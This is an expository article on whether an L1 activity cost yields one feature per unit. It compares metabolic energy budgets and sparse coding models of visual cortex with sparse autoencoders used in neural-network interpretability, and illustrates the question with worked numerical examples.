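# Does an L1 cost on activity produce one feature per unit? Energy-efficient coding in brains and sparse autoencoders in interpretability

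## Units, features and the cost of activity

An L1 cost on activity is a penalty that rises with the summed size of the activations of all units in a neural system. In brains the cost is metabolic, because firing uses energy and the supply is limited. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the internal quantities of an artificial neural network stand for, include the cost in the training objective of sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks that re-express another network's activity through a few active elements at a time. Researchers in both fields have linked the cost to a code in which each unit responds to one thing. Such a code sometimes results, but sometimes a system reaches a low cost with units that still respond to several unrelated things.

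### Units and features

A unit is one coordinate of a representation. It may be a biological neuron, an artificial neuron, or a latent, which is a unit in the hidden layer of a sparse autoencoder. In a layer of three units, the response to an input is a list of three numbers, such as (5, 0, 0). A feature is a property of the input that the representation encodes, such as the presence of a cat in a picture.

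Suppose three units encode cats, cars and clocks. If a cat produces the activations (1, 0, 0), a car (0, 1, 0) and a clock (0, 0, 1), every unit is monosemantic, meaning it responds to only one feature. If a cat produces (1, 1, 0), a car (0, 1, 1) and a clock (1, 0, 1), every unit is mixed, because it responds to two features. Interpretability researchers call mixed units polysemantic, and neuroscientists call them mixed-selective. They are common in trained networks. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

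The mixed code in this example loses no information, because its three patterns point in independent directions and a later layer can work out exactly how much cat, car and clock is present. Mixing therefore doesn't always mean that there are too few units for the features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two features that sit on the axes of two neurons. Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the two feature directions stay at right angles, and rotating back restores the original code.

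Adding a fourth feature, a tree with the pattern (1, 1, 1), puts four features in three dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. Unlike the earlier codes, this one is ambiguous. A tree at strength 2 gives (2, 2, 2), and so do a cat, a car and a clock together at strength 1 each. The activations alone are not enough to tell these apart, but if features are assumed to be rare, the tree is more likely, because it requires only one feature to be present instead of three. In their definition, Shi and colleagues count overlapping directions as superposition only if some decoder can read each feature back to a stated accuracy. They also show that this can fail when several features are present. Three features at 120 degrees to one another in a plane can be recovered exactly when one is present, but all three at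 equal strength cancel to zero, which is also the response to an input with no features.

### Three costs

The L0 cost of a response is the number of active units, the L1 cost is the sum of absolute activations, and the L2 cost is the sum of squared activations. They rank the same responses differently:

| Activations of three units | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0, 0) | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| (3, 1, 1) | 3 | 5 | 11 |
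| (3, 4, 0) | 2 | 7 | 25 |

Of the three costs, L1 is the best candidate for a measure of energy use. Schölvinck, Howarth and Attwell (2008), in *The cortical energy needed for conscious perception*, use an energy budget in which a neuron's own spikes consume energy in proportion to its firing rate, and the signals it receives consume energy in proportion to the firing rates of the neurons that send them. *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* gives a similar formula for neural tissue's glucose consumption, in which the rate is the sum of a constant, a term proportional to the average firing rate, and a term for synaptic transmission. Multiplying the average firing rate by the number of neurons gives the summed rate. Because firing rates cannot be negative, this equals the sum of their absolute values, which is the L1 cost.

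This step is approximate. Schölvinck and colleagues attribute 25–50% of brain energy to resting potentials and housekeeping, which silent neurons also need. That share cancels out when comparing two codes on the same set of neurons, but not when one code needs more neurons. If a spike uses more energy in one neuron than in another, the total energy is a weighted sum of the neurons' activity rather than a plain sum.

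An L0 cost is the natural choice if what matters is whether a neuron fires at all. *Sparse models for Computer Vision* (2017) supports this choice, arguing that over short times the switch from silence to activity is far more significant than smooth changes in firing rate. According to *Beyond $\ell_1$ sparse coding in V1* (2023), an L1 penalty limits average activity, and with it metabolic energy, but not the number of active neurons. For example, the first two rows of the table have equal L1 costs, but one has a single active unit and the other has three.

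Researchers who want few active units often train with L1 instead of L0, because L0 doesn't provide a useful gradient. Lowering an activation from 0.5 to 0.4, for example, doesn't change the number of active units. It does lower L1 by 0.1, as does lowering an activation from 0.1 to zero, so the pressure to switch a unit off stays the same as its activation shrinks. L2 squares each activation, so its pressure fades. Going from 5 to 4.9 lowers L2 by 0.99, but going from 0.1 to zero lowers it by only 0.01. L2 therefore tends to leave many small activations where L1 leaves zeros.

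L1 and L2 costs also behave differently under rotation, and much of the argument about single-feature units depends on this difference. Rotating the response (5, 0, 0) by about 53 degrees in the plane of the first two units gives (3, 4, 0). The L2 cost stays at 25, but the L1 cost rises from 5 to 7. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) states the general rule for penalties on weights, and the algebra is the same for activations. Any rotation or reflection preserves a sum of squares, but only special transformations, such as reordering the units, preserve a sum of absolute values. An L2 cost therefore does not favor aligning features with units. With an L1 cost, a feature that occurs alone has the lowest cost when it lies along the axis of a single unit.

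This advantage depends on the data. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth's *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) considers four neurons that encode a point on a circle, with preferred directions a quarter-turn apart. If the points are spread evenly around the circle, the summed activity averages 4/π, about 1.27, no matter how the four preferred directions are rotated together. An L1 cost can therefore single out an orientation only if some directions in the data differ from others.

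### Sparse, selective, localised

"One feature per unit" means that a code is selective: each unit responds to only one feature. This is easy to confuse with two other properties. A code is sparse if few units are active on any one input, and localised if each feature has only one unit. Whether an L1 cost yields monosemantic units is a question about selectivity, but people usually measure sparseness.

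The table below shows a code on three units for six features, which occur one at a time and are either present or absent.

| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Clock | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tree | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Boat | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shoe | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The code is as sparse as a code that responds to every feature can be, and it loses no information, because the six patterns are all different. Every unit still responds to more than one feature.

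In such a table, neuroscientists use population sparseness to describe how few units respond to one stimulus (a row) and lifetime sparseness to describe how few stimuli drive one unit (a column). Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, note that the averages of the two need not agree, though they must if one only counts units as on or off. A common index for both is one minus the ratio of the squared mean response to the mean squared response. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development in primary visual cortex (V1)* applies this index in both directions and reports that the two scores correlate surprisingly poorly for some coding schemes. In the table above, every row scores 0.67, the most that three units allow, and every column scores 0.70 out of a possible 0.83. A unit can therefore respond to two unrelated things and still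 have a fairly high lifetime score.

Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008), in *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, recorded from rats and found that fewer than 5% of neurons fired strongly at any instant, although the neurons' frequency tuning was broad. Activity was sparse because half the neurons did not respond to any of the simple sounds, and responses were often brief and mostly small.

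A code can also be selective without being sparse. If one unit responds only to cats, another only to cars and a third only to clocks, all three will be active on a picture that contains all three objects. A selective code is therefore sparse only when features are rare.

Localisation, meaning one unit per feature, is a separate property. Foldiak and Endres stress that a local code, in which neurons are highly selective for single items, may still devote several neurons to the same item. An L1 cost does not prevent this. If two units have the same effect on whatever reads them, a feature of strength 2 can appear as (2, 0) or (1, 1), and L1 is 2 either way. L0 is lower for the single unit (1 against 2), while squared L2 is lower for the pair (2 against 4). An L1 cost might therefore limit each unit to one feature and still leave several units representing the same feature.

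Capacity is also a reason to expect sparse codes that are not selective. A hundred on-off neurons can represent at most a hundred items if each item has its own neuron, but they can form about 75 million patterns with exactly five neurons active at once.

A low summed cost does not by itself guarantee sparseness. Foldiak and Endres give the counterexample of perfectly correlated units. If three units respond (5, 5, 5) to one input in ten and are silent otherwise, the average L1 cost is only 1.5, but all three are active whenever any one is. Silence on all inputs would reduce the cost to zero. The cost must therefore be combined with an objective that requires the units to carry information about the input, which in a sparse autoencoder is reconstruction.

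### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, takes the activation vector x of some layer in another network and tries to rebuild it from a small number of active latents. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder computes the latents f and a decoder computes the reconstruction x̂:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

W_e and W_d are matrices of weights, b_e and b_d are constant offsets, and the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_d is a direction in the activation space of the original network. The set of columns is the dictionary, and each latent says how much of its column to add. Training minimises, on average over many activation vectors, the loss

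$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 cost, which needs no absolute-value signs because the latents cannot be negative. λ sets the weight of this cost. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. A dictionary with more directions than the layer has neurons can accommodate features in superposition.

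In the four-feature example, the L1 term determines which of two perfect reconstructions has the lower loss. Each of the four patterns has a latent, with a decoder column of length 1 in the pattern's direction. The activation vector (2, 2, 2) can be reconstructed by the tree latent at 3.46 or by the cat, car and clock latents at 1.41 each. The L1 costs are 3.46 and 4.24, so the loss is lower for the tree, even if the picture really held a cat, a car and a clock. The vector also overlaps with all four directions, so projecting onto them would give 2.83 for each of the cat, car and clock latents. To leave only the tree latent active, the encoder's weights and offsets have to bring those three values down to zero.

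*Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the earlier literature, found few papers that used the L1 penalty in sparse autoencoders, although it was already established in sparse coding. The penalty later became the standard choice, but it pulls active latents below their proper values, a bias called shrinkage. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys several designs that control sparsity by other means. For example, JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, and TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of latents active for each input.

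With the loss as written, dividing every latent by 100 and multiplying every decoder column by 100 cuts the L1 cost to a hundredth of its value without changing the reconstruction or switching off any latent. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) shows that this kind of rescaling can lower any smooth penalty whose minimum is at zero, but that it does not affect a TopK rule, because the number of active latents stays the same. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the rescaling problem as the reason for constraining the decoder.

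Bricken and colleagues closed the loophole by holding every decoder column to length 1. Sparse coding has an equivalent rule, which *Improved Training of Sparse Coding Variational Autoencoder via Weight Normalization* (2021) writes as a length of at most 1. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) dropped the constraint and changed the penalty instead, multiplying each latent by the length of its column:

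$$\lambda \sum_i f_i \, \lVert W_{d,i} \rVert_2$$

Dividing a latent by 100 now gains nothing, because its column is 100 times longer and the product stays put.

A penalty on the weights discourages shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to compensate, but doesn't rule it out. Suppose a latent's activation times its column length must equal 16, and the loss is the activation plus the squared column length. A column of length 1 gives a loss of 16 + 1 = 17, length 2 gives 8 + 4 = 12, and length 4 gives 4 + 16 = 20, so lengthening the column lowers the loss only up to a point. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds penalties of this sort to SAEs and points out that when all columns are normalised to length 1, the squared size of the decoder is constant, so the penalty affects only the encoder.

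### Where the penalty acts

The same L1 term can enter in three places, and evidence from one does not carry over automatically to the others.

An L1 cost can act on a network's own hidden layer while the network learns a task. The loss is then the task error plus λ times the summed activations of the layer. All the network's weights can adjust, so the penalty affects what the layer represents as well as how it represents it. The network may drop a feature that reduces the task error by less than it adds to the penalty. This is the nearest artificial counterpart to a brain that learns under an energy constraint. Here too, the network can lower the penalty by shrinking its activations and enlarging the weights that lead out of the layer to compensate. Bricken and colleagues tried to get monosemantic neurons by forcing sparse activity in this way, even training models in which only one neuron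 could be active at a time. That removed superposition, but individual neurons could still be polysemantic.

In a sparse coding model the penalty acts during inference. Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert (2026), in *Binary Sparse Codes*, set out the standard version: for each input x and dictionary D, the activities z are whatever minimises

$$\lVert x - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

and learning alternates between solving for z and improving D. The units compete on every input. Once one unit has accounted for some part of x, a second unit that does the same job adds cost without reducing the error. The price of this is a fresh optimisation for every input, where an SAE makes a single pass through its encoder.

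An SAE applies the L1 penalty to latents that a researcher has attached to an already trained network. Bricken and colleagues preferred this to classical dictionary learning partly because it scales to very large datasets. They also worried that iterative methods might be too strong and recover features that the network itself can't read from its activations. The energy interpretation doesn't apply to an SAE, because the penalty doesn't change the original network's weights or reduce the energy its activity uses. The original neurons also stay as mixed as they were. The L1 term here reflects an assumption that only a few features underlie each activation vector.

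## Energy budgets and sparse coding models of the brain

Neuroscientists were arguing that a few active units can be enough to describe an input long before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder. They first reasoned that impulses use a lot of energy, so a nervous system should use as few of them as the message allows. Physiologists later estimated how much energy impulses use, and modellers built a preference for low activity into a learning rule for images.

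### Economising on impulses

Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, asked what the relays between the sense organs and the cortex are for. One answer was that they recode sensory messages to reduce redundancy, meaning the share of a channel's capacity that the messages leave unused, while losing little information. Barlow considered a nerve with F fibres and R time slots per second, in which each slot holds one impulse or none. If each fibre carries I impulses per second on average, the capacity is

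$$C = -FR\left[\frac{I}{R}\log\frac{I}{R} + \left(1-\frac{I}{R}\right)\log\left(1-\frac{I}{R}\right)\right]$$

A neuron can carry the most information when impulses fill half of its time slots. Barlow assumed that neurons normally fire below that level, where fewer impulses mean a smaller capacity. Carrying the same information with fewer impulses therefore leaves less capacity unused. The best code uses fewer impulses for more common inputs.

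Barlow's example has two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres, X and Y. Both inputs are fairly rare, and B almost never fires without A. With illustrative frequencies, the cheapest code that loses no information is this:

| Input | Frequency | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 12% | 1 | 0 |
| A alone | 7% | 0 | 1 |
| B alone | 1% | 1 | 1 |

The average number of impulses per time slot falls from 0.32 in the input to 0.21 in the output. X fires whenever B does, but Y fires when A and B differ, which depends on both inputs. We could call Y a detector of a single feature, the difference, or a mixed unit that responds to two separate events. We can't tell from the code's economy which description is right. With a third output fibre, each of the three events could have its own fibre, and the average would fall slightly further, to 0.20 impulses per slot.

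Adding fibres can save many more impulses than this. A single fibre can carry one bit per time slot only by firing in half the slots. Ten fibres can carry the same bit if each fires in about 1.3% of slots, for a total of 0.13 impulses per slot instead of 0.5. Because the sensory cortex has far more cells than incoming fibres, Barlow expected activity there to be very low. He speculated that a handful of cells, or even one, might represent the whole sensory scene at any instant. If a million cells together fired ten impulses per second, each cell would fire about once a day.

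The second of five "dogmas" in Barlow's *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*, is that sensory systems aim for the most complete representation with the fewest active neurons. According to Sejnowski's *Horace Barlow* (2021), Barlow rejected "pontifical cells", which would each stand for a whole object, in favor of "cardinal cells", which each stand for a particular combination of an object's features, so that several cells together represent the object. Barlow's proposal therefore concerns both what each cell represents and how many cells are active, but the economy of impulses supports only the claim about how many are active.

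### The price of a spike

Levy and Baxter (1996), in *Energy-efficient neural codes*, asked what level of activity gives the most information per unit of energy. Suppose each neuron is either silent, at a cost of 1, or active, at a cost of r, and a fraction p of neurons is active at a time. If the neurons are independent and free of noise, the information per unit of energy is

$$\frac{-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)}{(1-p)+rp}$$

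Setting the derivative to zero gives a compact condition for the best p:

$$p=(1-p)^r$$

If an active neuron uses as much energy as a silent one (r = 1), half the neurons should be active. If it uses 10 times as much (r = 10), the best fraction is about 16%, and at r = 100 it is about 3%. At that ratio, the optimal code carries about two and a half times as much information per unit of energy as a code with half the neurons active.

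The absence of noise is a strong assumption. Barta and Kostal (2019) point out in *The effect of inhibition on rate code efficiency indicators* that realistic noise makes the problem much harder to solve analytically, so studies of noisy neurons mostly rely on numerical analysis of single cells and simplified populations. Noise can also make some redundancy worth its energy, because a spare impulse can preserve the message if another fails.

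The value of r depends on physiology. *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001) estimates it for rodents by counting the ions that cross cell membranes during signalling and the molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, needed to pump them back. One spike, together with the synaptic transmission it triggers, uses about 7.1 × 10⁸ ATP molecules. Maintaining the resting potentials of a neuron and its accompanying glial cell uses about 4.4 × 10⁸ per second. At an average of 4 spikes per second, the spikes themselves account for 47% of the signalling energy, the effects of the transmitter glutamate on receiving cells for 34%, and resting potentials for 13%.

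Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, scaled this budget up to human neurons, which have longer branches and more synapses, and arrived at 2.4 × 10⁹ ATP molecules per spike. Lennie then calculated the average firing rate from the cortex's measured glucose consumption, which supplies about 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules per minute. Half of these go to pumping ions, mostly to maintain resting potentials, leaving 3.9 × 10²⁰ per minute for spikes. That is enough for an average of 0.16 spikes per second in each of the cortex's 19 billion neurons. If a strong signal is 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, or 50 per second, only one neuron in 312 can send one at any time, and only if the others are silent.

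The estimate is sensitive to its inputs. Raising the ion pump's share of energy from 40% to 60%, the range in the literature, increases the sustainable rate from 0.02 to 0.30 spikes per second. When Lennie chose extreme values that all lowered the energy used per spike or raised the energy available, the rate rose to 0.94, which would allow about one neuron in 53 to signal strongly. The exact number is uncertain, but across these estimates only a small fraction of cortical neurons can be strongly active at once.

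The cortex as a whole also has too little energy to work at the most efficient level of activity. Lennie estimates that a neuron signaling strongly uses more than 100 times as much energy as one at rest over the same period, which puts Levy and Baxter's optimum at about 3% of neurons active. The energy supply supports only about a tenth of that across the whole cortex. A region could still work near the optimum if most other regions were quiet, and Lennie suggests that attention may partly serve to allocate the energy.

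### The amount of activity and its meaning

An energy budget limits how many neurons are active, but doesn't determine which features drive them. Attwell and Laughlin compared several ways to represent 100 conditions that occur one at a time. Let R be the energy a neuron uses at rest and A the extra energy it uses when active. With a separate neuron for each condition, the total energy is 100R + A. With a different pair of neurons for each condition, 15 neurons are enough, because they form 105 pairs. With groups of three, 10 neurons are enough. The table gives the totals for three firing rates of the active neurons.

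| Active neurons per condition | Neurons needed | Energy | 0.62 spikes/s (A = R) | 4 spikes/s (A = 6.4R) | 40 spikes/s (A = 64R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100R + A | 101R | 106.4R | 164R |
| 2 | 15 | 15R + 2A | 17R | 27.8R | 143R |
| 3 | 10 | 10R + 3A | 13R | 29.2R | 202R |

At 4 spikes per second, representing each condition with a pair of neurons uses about a quarter of the energy of giving each condition its own neuron. Attwell and Laughlin estimate that one neuron per condition uses the least energy only when firing rates exceed 60 spikes per second for 100 conditions, or 600 for 1,000.

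In the code that uses pairs, each neuron responds to about 13 conditions. One could assign the pairs so that those 13 have something in common, but a random assignment uses exactly as much energy. The efficient code in this example is sparse, with 2 of 15 neurons active, but its units are mixed unless something other than energy organises them. The code also works only if conditions occur one at a time, because the pairs 1–2 and 3–4 together activate the same four neurons as the pairs 1–3 and 2–4.

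The dedicated neurons use so much energy because of the resting energy R. If R were zero, the three codes would use A, 2A and 3A, and one neuron per condition would use the least energy at every firing rate. An L1 penalty, including the one in a sparse autoencoder, does not include R, so it can favor a different code than the full energy budget does when the number of units can vary.

Stronger conclusions about selectivity require further assumptions about the code. For example, *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) proves that low energy use favors selective units in certain linear codes with nonnegative activity.

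### Learning a dictionary for images

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code for natural images*, replaced the abstract conditions with photographs. They treated a small patch of an image, I(x, y), as a weighted sum of learned patterns φ, called basis functions, which together form a dictionary:

$$I(x,y)\approx\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

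The weight aᵢ is the activity of unit i. It can be positive or negative, unlike a firing rate or an SAE latent. Up to scaling constants, the activities and basis functions minimise the usual sparse coding objective, with a general penalty S in place of the L1 cost:

$$E=\sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2+\lambda\sum_i S(a_i)$$

Olshausen and Field considered three forms of S: |a| (which gives the L1 cost), log(1 + a²), and −exp(−a²). All three favor concentrated activity over spread-out activity with the same sum of squares. The responses (5, 0, 0) and (3, 4, 0) have L1 costs of 5 and 7, logarithmic costs of 3.3 and 5.1, and exponential costs of about −2 and −1.

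The L1 penalty is directly connected to the energy argument. Suppose neurons signal with graded firing rates and use energy in proportion to the rate. For a given average rate, an exponential distribution of rates has the greatest entropy, so without noise it can carry the most information. The negative logarithm of its density is a constant plus a term proportional to the rate, and that term matches an L1 penalty on nonnegative activities. Adding the penalty is therefore equivalent to assuming in advance that activities follow this exponential distribution. For signed activities, the equivalent assumption is a Laplace distribution, which is exponential on both sides of zero.

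During inference, the basis functions stay fixed while the activities settle for one patch. If r is the residual, the part of the patch that the model has not yet reconstructed, each activity changes in proportion to

$$\phi_i\cdot r-\frac{\lambda}{2}S'(a_i)$$

A unit's activity grows as long as its basis function matches the residual strongly enough to overcome the penalty. The units compete because they all share the same residual.

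During learning, the activities stay fixed and each basis function moves a little in the direction of the average of aᵢr. This makes it more like whatever was missing from the reconstruction when its unit was active. Olshausen and Field also adjusted the lengths of the basis functions to keep the variance of each activity at a set level. Otherwise, shrinking the activities and lengthening the basis functions to match would lower the sparsity cost without changing the reconstruction. SAE researchers later met the same problem.

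They trained 192 basis functions on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes, which they first filtered to even out the strength of coarse and fine detail. The functions started from random values, and most became localised, oriented and tuned to a particular scale. Each of these resembled a short piece of edge or a few parallel stripes in one part of the patch. Their shapes are close to Gabor filters, which are stripes that fade out under a bell-shaped window. They are also close to the receptive fields of simple cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. A cell's receptive field is the pattern of light and dark to which it responds.

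In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), Olshausen and Field extended the model to dictionaries with more basis functions than input dimensions, like those of the SAEs used to find features in superposition. Many sets of activities can then reconstruct the same patch equally well, and the penalty determines which one the model uses.

### The penalty and the photographs

Whether the edges come from the penalty or the photographs matters to anyone applying the penalty to other data. The photographs alone are not enough to produce them. Principal component analysis has no such penalty and looks for orthogonal directions that capture as much variance as possible. When it is applied to natural images, most of the patterns it learns extend across the whole patch. It uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, which contain little information about where an edge begins and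 ends.

The penalty alone is not enough either. If random images have a Gaussian distribution and are filtered so that all directions have equal variance and no correlations remain, rotating the data leaves its distribution unchanged. Every set of perpendicular directions then has the same average L1 penalty, so minimizing the penalty does not single out any of them. Photographs differ because responses along some directions are heavy-tailed, meaning that they are close to zero most of the time and occasionally very large. At equal variance, these directions tend to have a lower L1 penalty.

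Olshausen and Field also trained the model on artificial images built from known ingredients. Some images were made from a few isolated pixels, some from a few gratings that filled the patch, and some from Gabor-like patterns. In each case, the model learned the ingredients used. This suggests that the penalty isn't biased towards edges and that the localised edge filters learned from natural images largely reflect the structure of those images, though these test cases were favorable ones.

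Independent component analysis, or ICA, supports the same division. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "independent components" of natural scenes are edge filters*, used as many filters as input dimensions and computed each activity in a single linear step, a = Wx, with no competition during inference. ICA looks for filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible. If one assumes that the outputs follow a Laplace distribution, this means maximising the average of

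$$\log|\det W|-\sum_i|a_i|$$

The sum is an L1 cost, up to a scale factor. The determinant term prevents the filters from shrinking to zero. When the data have equal variance in all directions and W is restricted to rotations, the determinant is constant, and ICA reduces to finding the rotation with the lowest average L1 cost. Bell and Sejnowski's choice of nonlinearity implies a slightly different penalty, which approaches |a| for large activities. They also obtained localised, oriented filters, so learning edge filters requires neither a larger dictionary nor an iterative search for the activities.

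Changing the form of the penalty changes the filters in their details. Rehn and Sommer (2007), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input predicts the diverse shapes of cortical receptive fields*, penalised the number of active units instead of their summed activity, an approach they called hard sparseness. The difference is easiest to see with one unit whose basis function has length 1 and whose match to the patch is c, with c positive. Minimising the squared error plus λ times the cost gives

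| Penalty | Activity of the unit | c = 3, λ = 1 | c = 0.8, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| L0 | c if c² is greater than λ, otherwise zero | 3 | 0 |

L1 shrinks strong responses and keeps some weak ones, while L0 removes weak responses and leaves strong ones intact. Rehn and Sommer's model learned both oriented edge filters and small, round filters with no preferred orientation. They compared these shapes with recordings from monkey V1 and found that hard sparseness, the L0 constraint, matched the variety of real receptive fields better than Olshausen and Field's model did. If V1 is better described by few active neurons than by low summed activity, the L1 cost may work because it approximates a count of active neurons.

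Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, write that the conditions under which sparse coding generates Gabor filters are still unknown. They also mention that Gabor filters appear in convolutional networks trained to recognise objects. Training for those networks usually includes no penalty on activity, although the filters' small size forces them to be localised. Finding Gabor filters in a system is therefore weak evidence that the system was minimising an L1 cost.

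### Edge filters as feature detectors

An edge unit in such a model responds when the image contains a matching edge. Whether this makes the unit monosemantic depends partly on how the model computes its activity. Suppose a linear filter responds half as strongly to a tilted edge as to a vertical edge of the same contrast. It then responds equally to a vertical edge at contrast 1 and a tilted edge at contrast 2, so its output alone cannot distinguish them. ICA units have this ambiguity. In Olshausen and Field's model, a second unit that matches the tilted edge can account for it completely, which leaves the first unit close to zero. This competition during inference makes the units more selective than their basis functions alone would suggest.

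Activity can also be negative, so the same unit can represent a change from light to dark with a positive value and a change from dark to light with a negative one. Interpretability researchers would normally count these as two features, and a ReLU encoder needs two latents to represent them. A neuron cannot fire at a negative rate either, so a brain would need two cells, or one cell whose firing rate can rise above or fall below a baseline.

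Physiologists originally used the term "feature detector" in a more specific sense. Barlow (1969), in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, recalls that Lettvin and colleagues reported in 1959 that five classes of cell in the frog's retina each respond to a different pattern in space and time. Barlow had earlier suggested that one type of retinal cell detects "snapworthy" objects, the small moving things that a frog tries to eat. That feature has a meaning outside the model, because the frog's behavior shows which objects count as snapworthy. An edge unit in a sparse coding model, by contrast, is learned only because it helps reconstruct image patches with little activity.

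A feature is defined as a property of the input, so "a light-to-dark edge here, at this angle" is a feature. A unit that responds only to that edge is monosemantic, even if the edge belongs to a cat in one picture and a car in another. This does not show that the model has found the true features of photographs. Olshausen and Field could check the results for their artificial images against a known list of ingredients, but no such list exists for natural scenes. Photographs are also not sums of parts, because a near object hides what is behind it instead of adding to it. A weighted sum of edges can rebuild a photograph with little activity, but the photographed scene need not consist of edges.

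## What an L1 cost favours: a calculation with two features

To check whether a low L1 cost gives each feature its own unit, we need to know the true features. We don't know them for photographs, so we invent an example with two features and two units, which is small enough that we can work out every cost by hand.

### Two codes for the same features

Let a and b be the strengths of two independent features, and let the two units take either sign, as they do in Olshausen and Field's model. The aligned code gives each feature its own unit:

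$$z_1=a,\qquad z_2=b$$

Rotating this code by 45 degrees makes both units mixed:

$$z_1=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad z_2=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}$$

A later layer can recover the features exactly from either code. It reads a and b directly from the aligned units, or computes them from the rotated units as (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. The squared readout weights add up to 2 in both cases, so neither code gets a lower cost by shrinking its activations and relying on larger readout weights. Any difference in cost comes from the rotation alone.

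The L1 cost of the aligned code is |a| + |b|. For the rotated code, one of the sums |a + b| and |a − b| equals |a| + |b|, and the other equals the difference between |a| and |b|. Together they make twice the larger strength, so the cost is

$$\frac{|a+b|+|a-b|}{\sqrt2}=\sqrt2\,\max(|a|,|b|)$$

If one feature occurs alone at strength 1, the cost is 1 in the aligned code and 1.41 in the rotated code. If both occur at strength 1, the cost is 2 in the aligned code and 1.41 in the rotated code. Rotation therefore raises the cost by 0.41 when one feature occurs alone and lowers it by 0.59 when both occur.

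### Where the balance tips

Suppose first that each feature is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The average of |a| is 1/2, so the aligned code has an L1 cost of 1. The larger of the two strengths averages 2/3, so the rotated code has an L1 cost of 0.94. The rotated code, which mixes the two features, therefore has the lower L1 cost, but only by about 6%.

Now suppose that each feature is present with probability p. When present it is +1 or −1, with equal chances, and otherwise it is 0. The aligned code costs 2p. The rotated code costs 1.41 whenever at least one feature is present, which happens with probability 2p − p², so its average cost is 1.414(2p − p²). The aligned code is cheaper when

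$$p<2-\sqrt2\approx0.59$$

| Features | L1, aligned | L1, rotated | L2, either code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [−1, 1] | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| ±1 with p = 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| ±1 with p = 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| ±1 with p = 1 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 2.00 |

Mixing the features raises the L1 cost by 34% at p = 0.1 and lowers it by 29% at p = 1. Only the features change between rows, while the penalty and the two codes stay the same.

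The shape of the L1 cost explains the reversal. On a plot of the two activations, responses with an L1 cost of 1 form a diamond with its corners on the axes, and responses with an L2 cost of 1 form a circle. The circle touches the diamond at its corners and bulges beyond its sides. Among responses at the same distance from zero, those on an axis therefore have the lowest L1 cost, and those on a diagonal have the highest.

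Uniform features fill a square. In the aligned code, the corners of the square lie on the diagonals, where L1 is highest. A 45-degree rotation moves the corners onto the axes, which lowers L1 at each corner from 2 to 1.41 but raises it at the middle of each side from 1 to 1.41. Averaged over the whole square, L1 falls slightly. Rare features form a cross instead, because most nonzero responses involve one feature at a time and lie on the axes. Rotating the cross moves those responses onto the diagonals, which raises their L1.

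An L2 cost gives a tie in every row because rotating a response doesn't change its distance from the origin. Something else has to break the tie. Dorrell and colleagues use a rule that activity cannot be negative.

An L0 cost, which counts active units, also favours the rotated code when p is above 2/3, and favours the aligned code when p is below 2/3. The average count is 2p for the aligned code and 4p − 3p² for the rotated code. At p = 1, both aligned units are always active, but only one rotated unit is, because either a + b or a − b is zero.

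### How sparse the features have to be

The threshold of 0.59 applies only to features that have a fixed strength when present. If the strength is instead uniform between −1 and 1, the aligned code has a lower L1 cost than the rotated one up to p ≈ 0.88. If the strength is Gaussian, the aligned code has a lower L1 cost for every p below 1. At p = 1, the features are purely Gaussian and the two codes have the same L1 cost.

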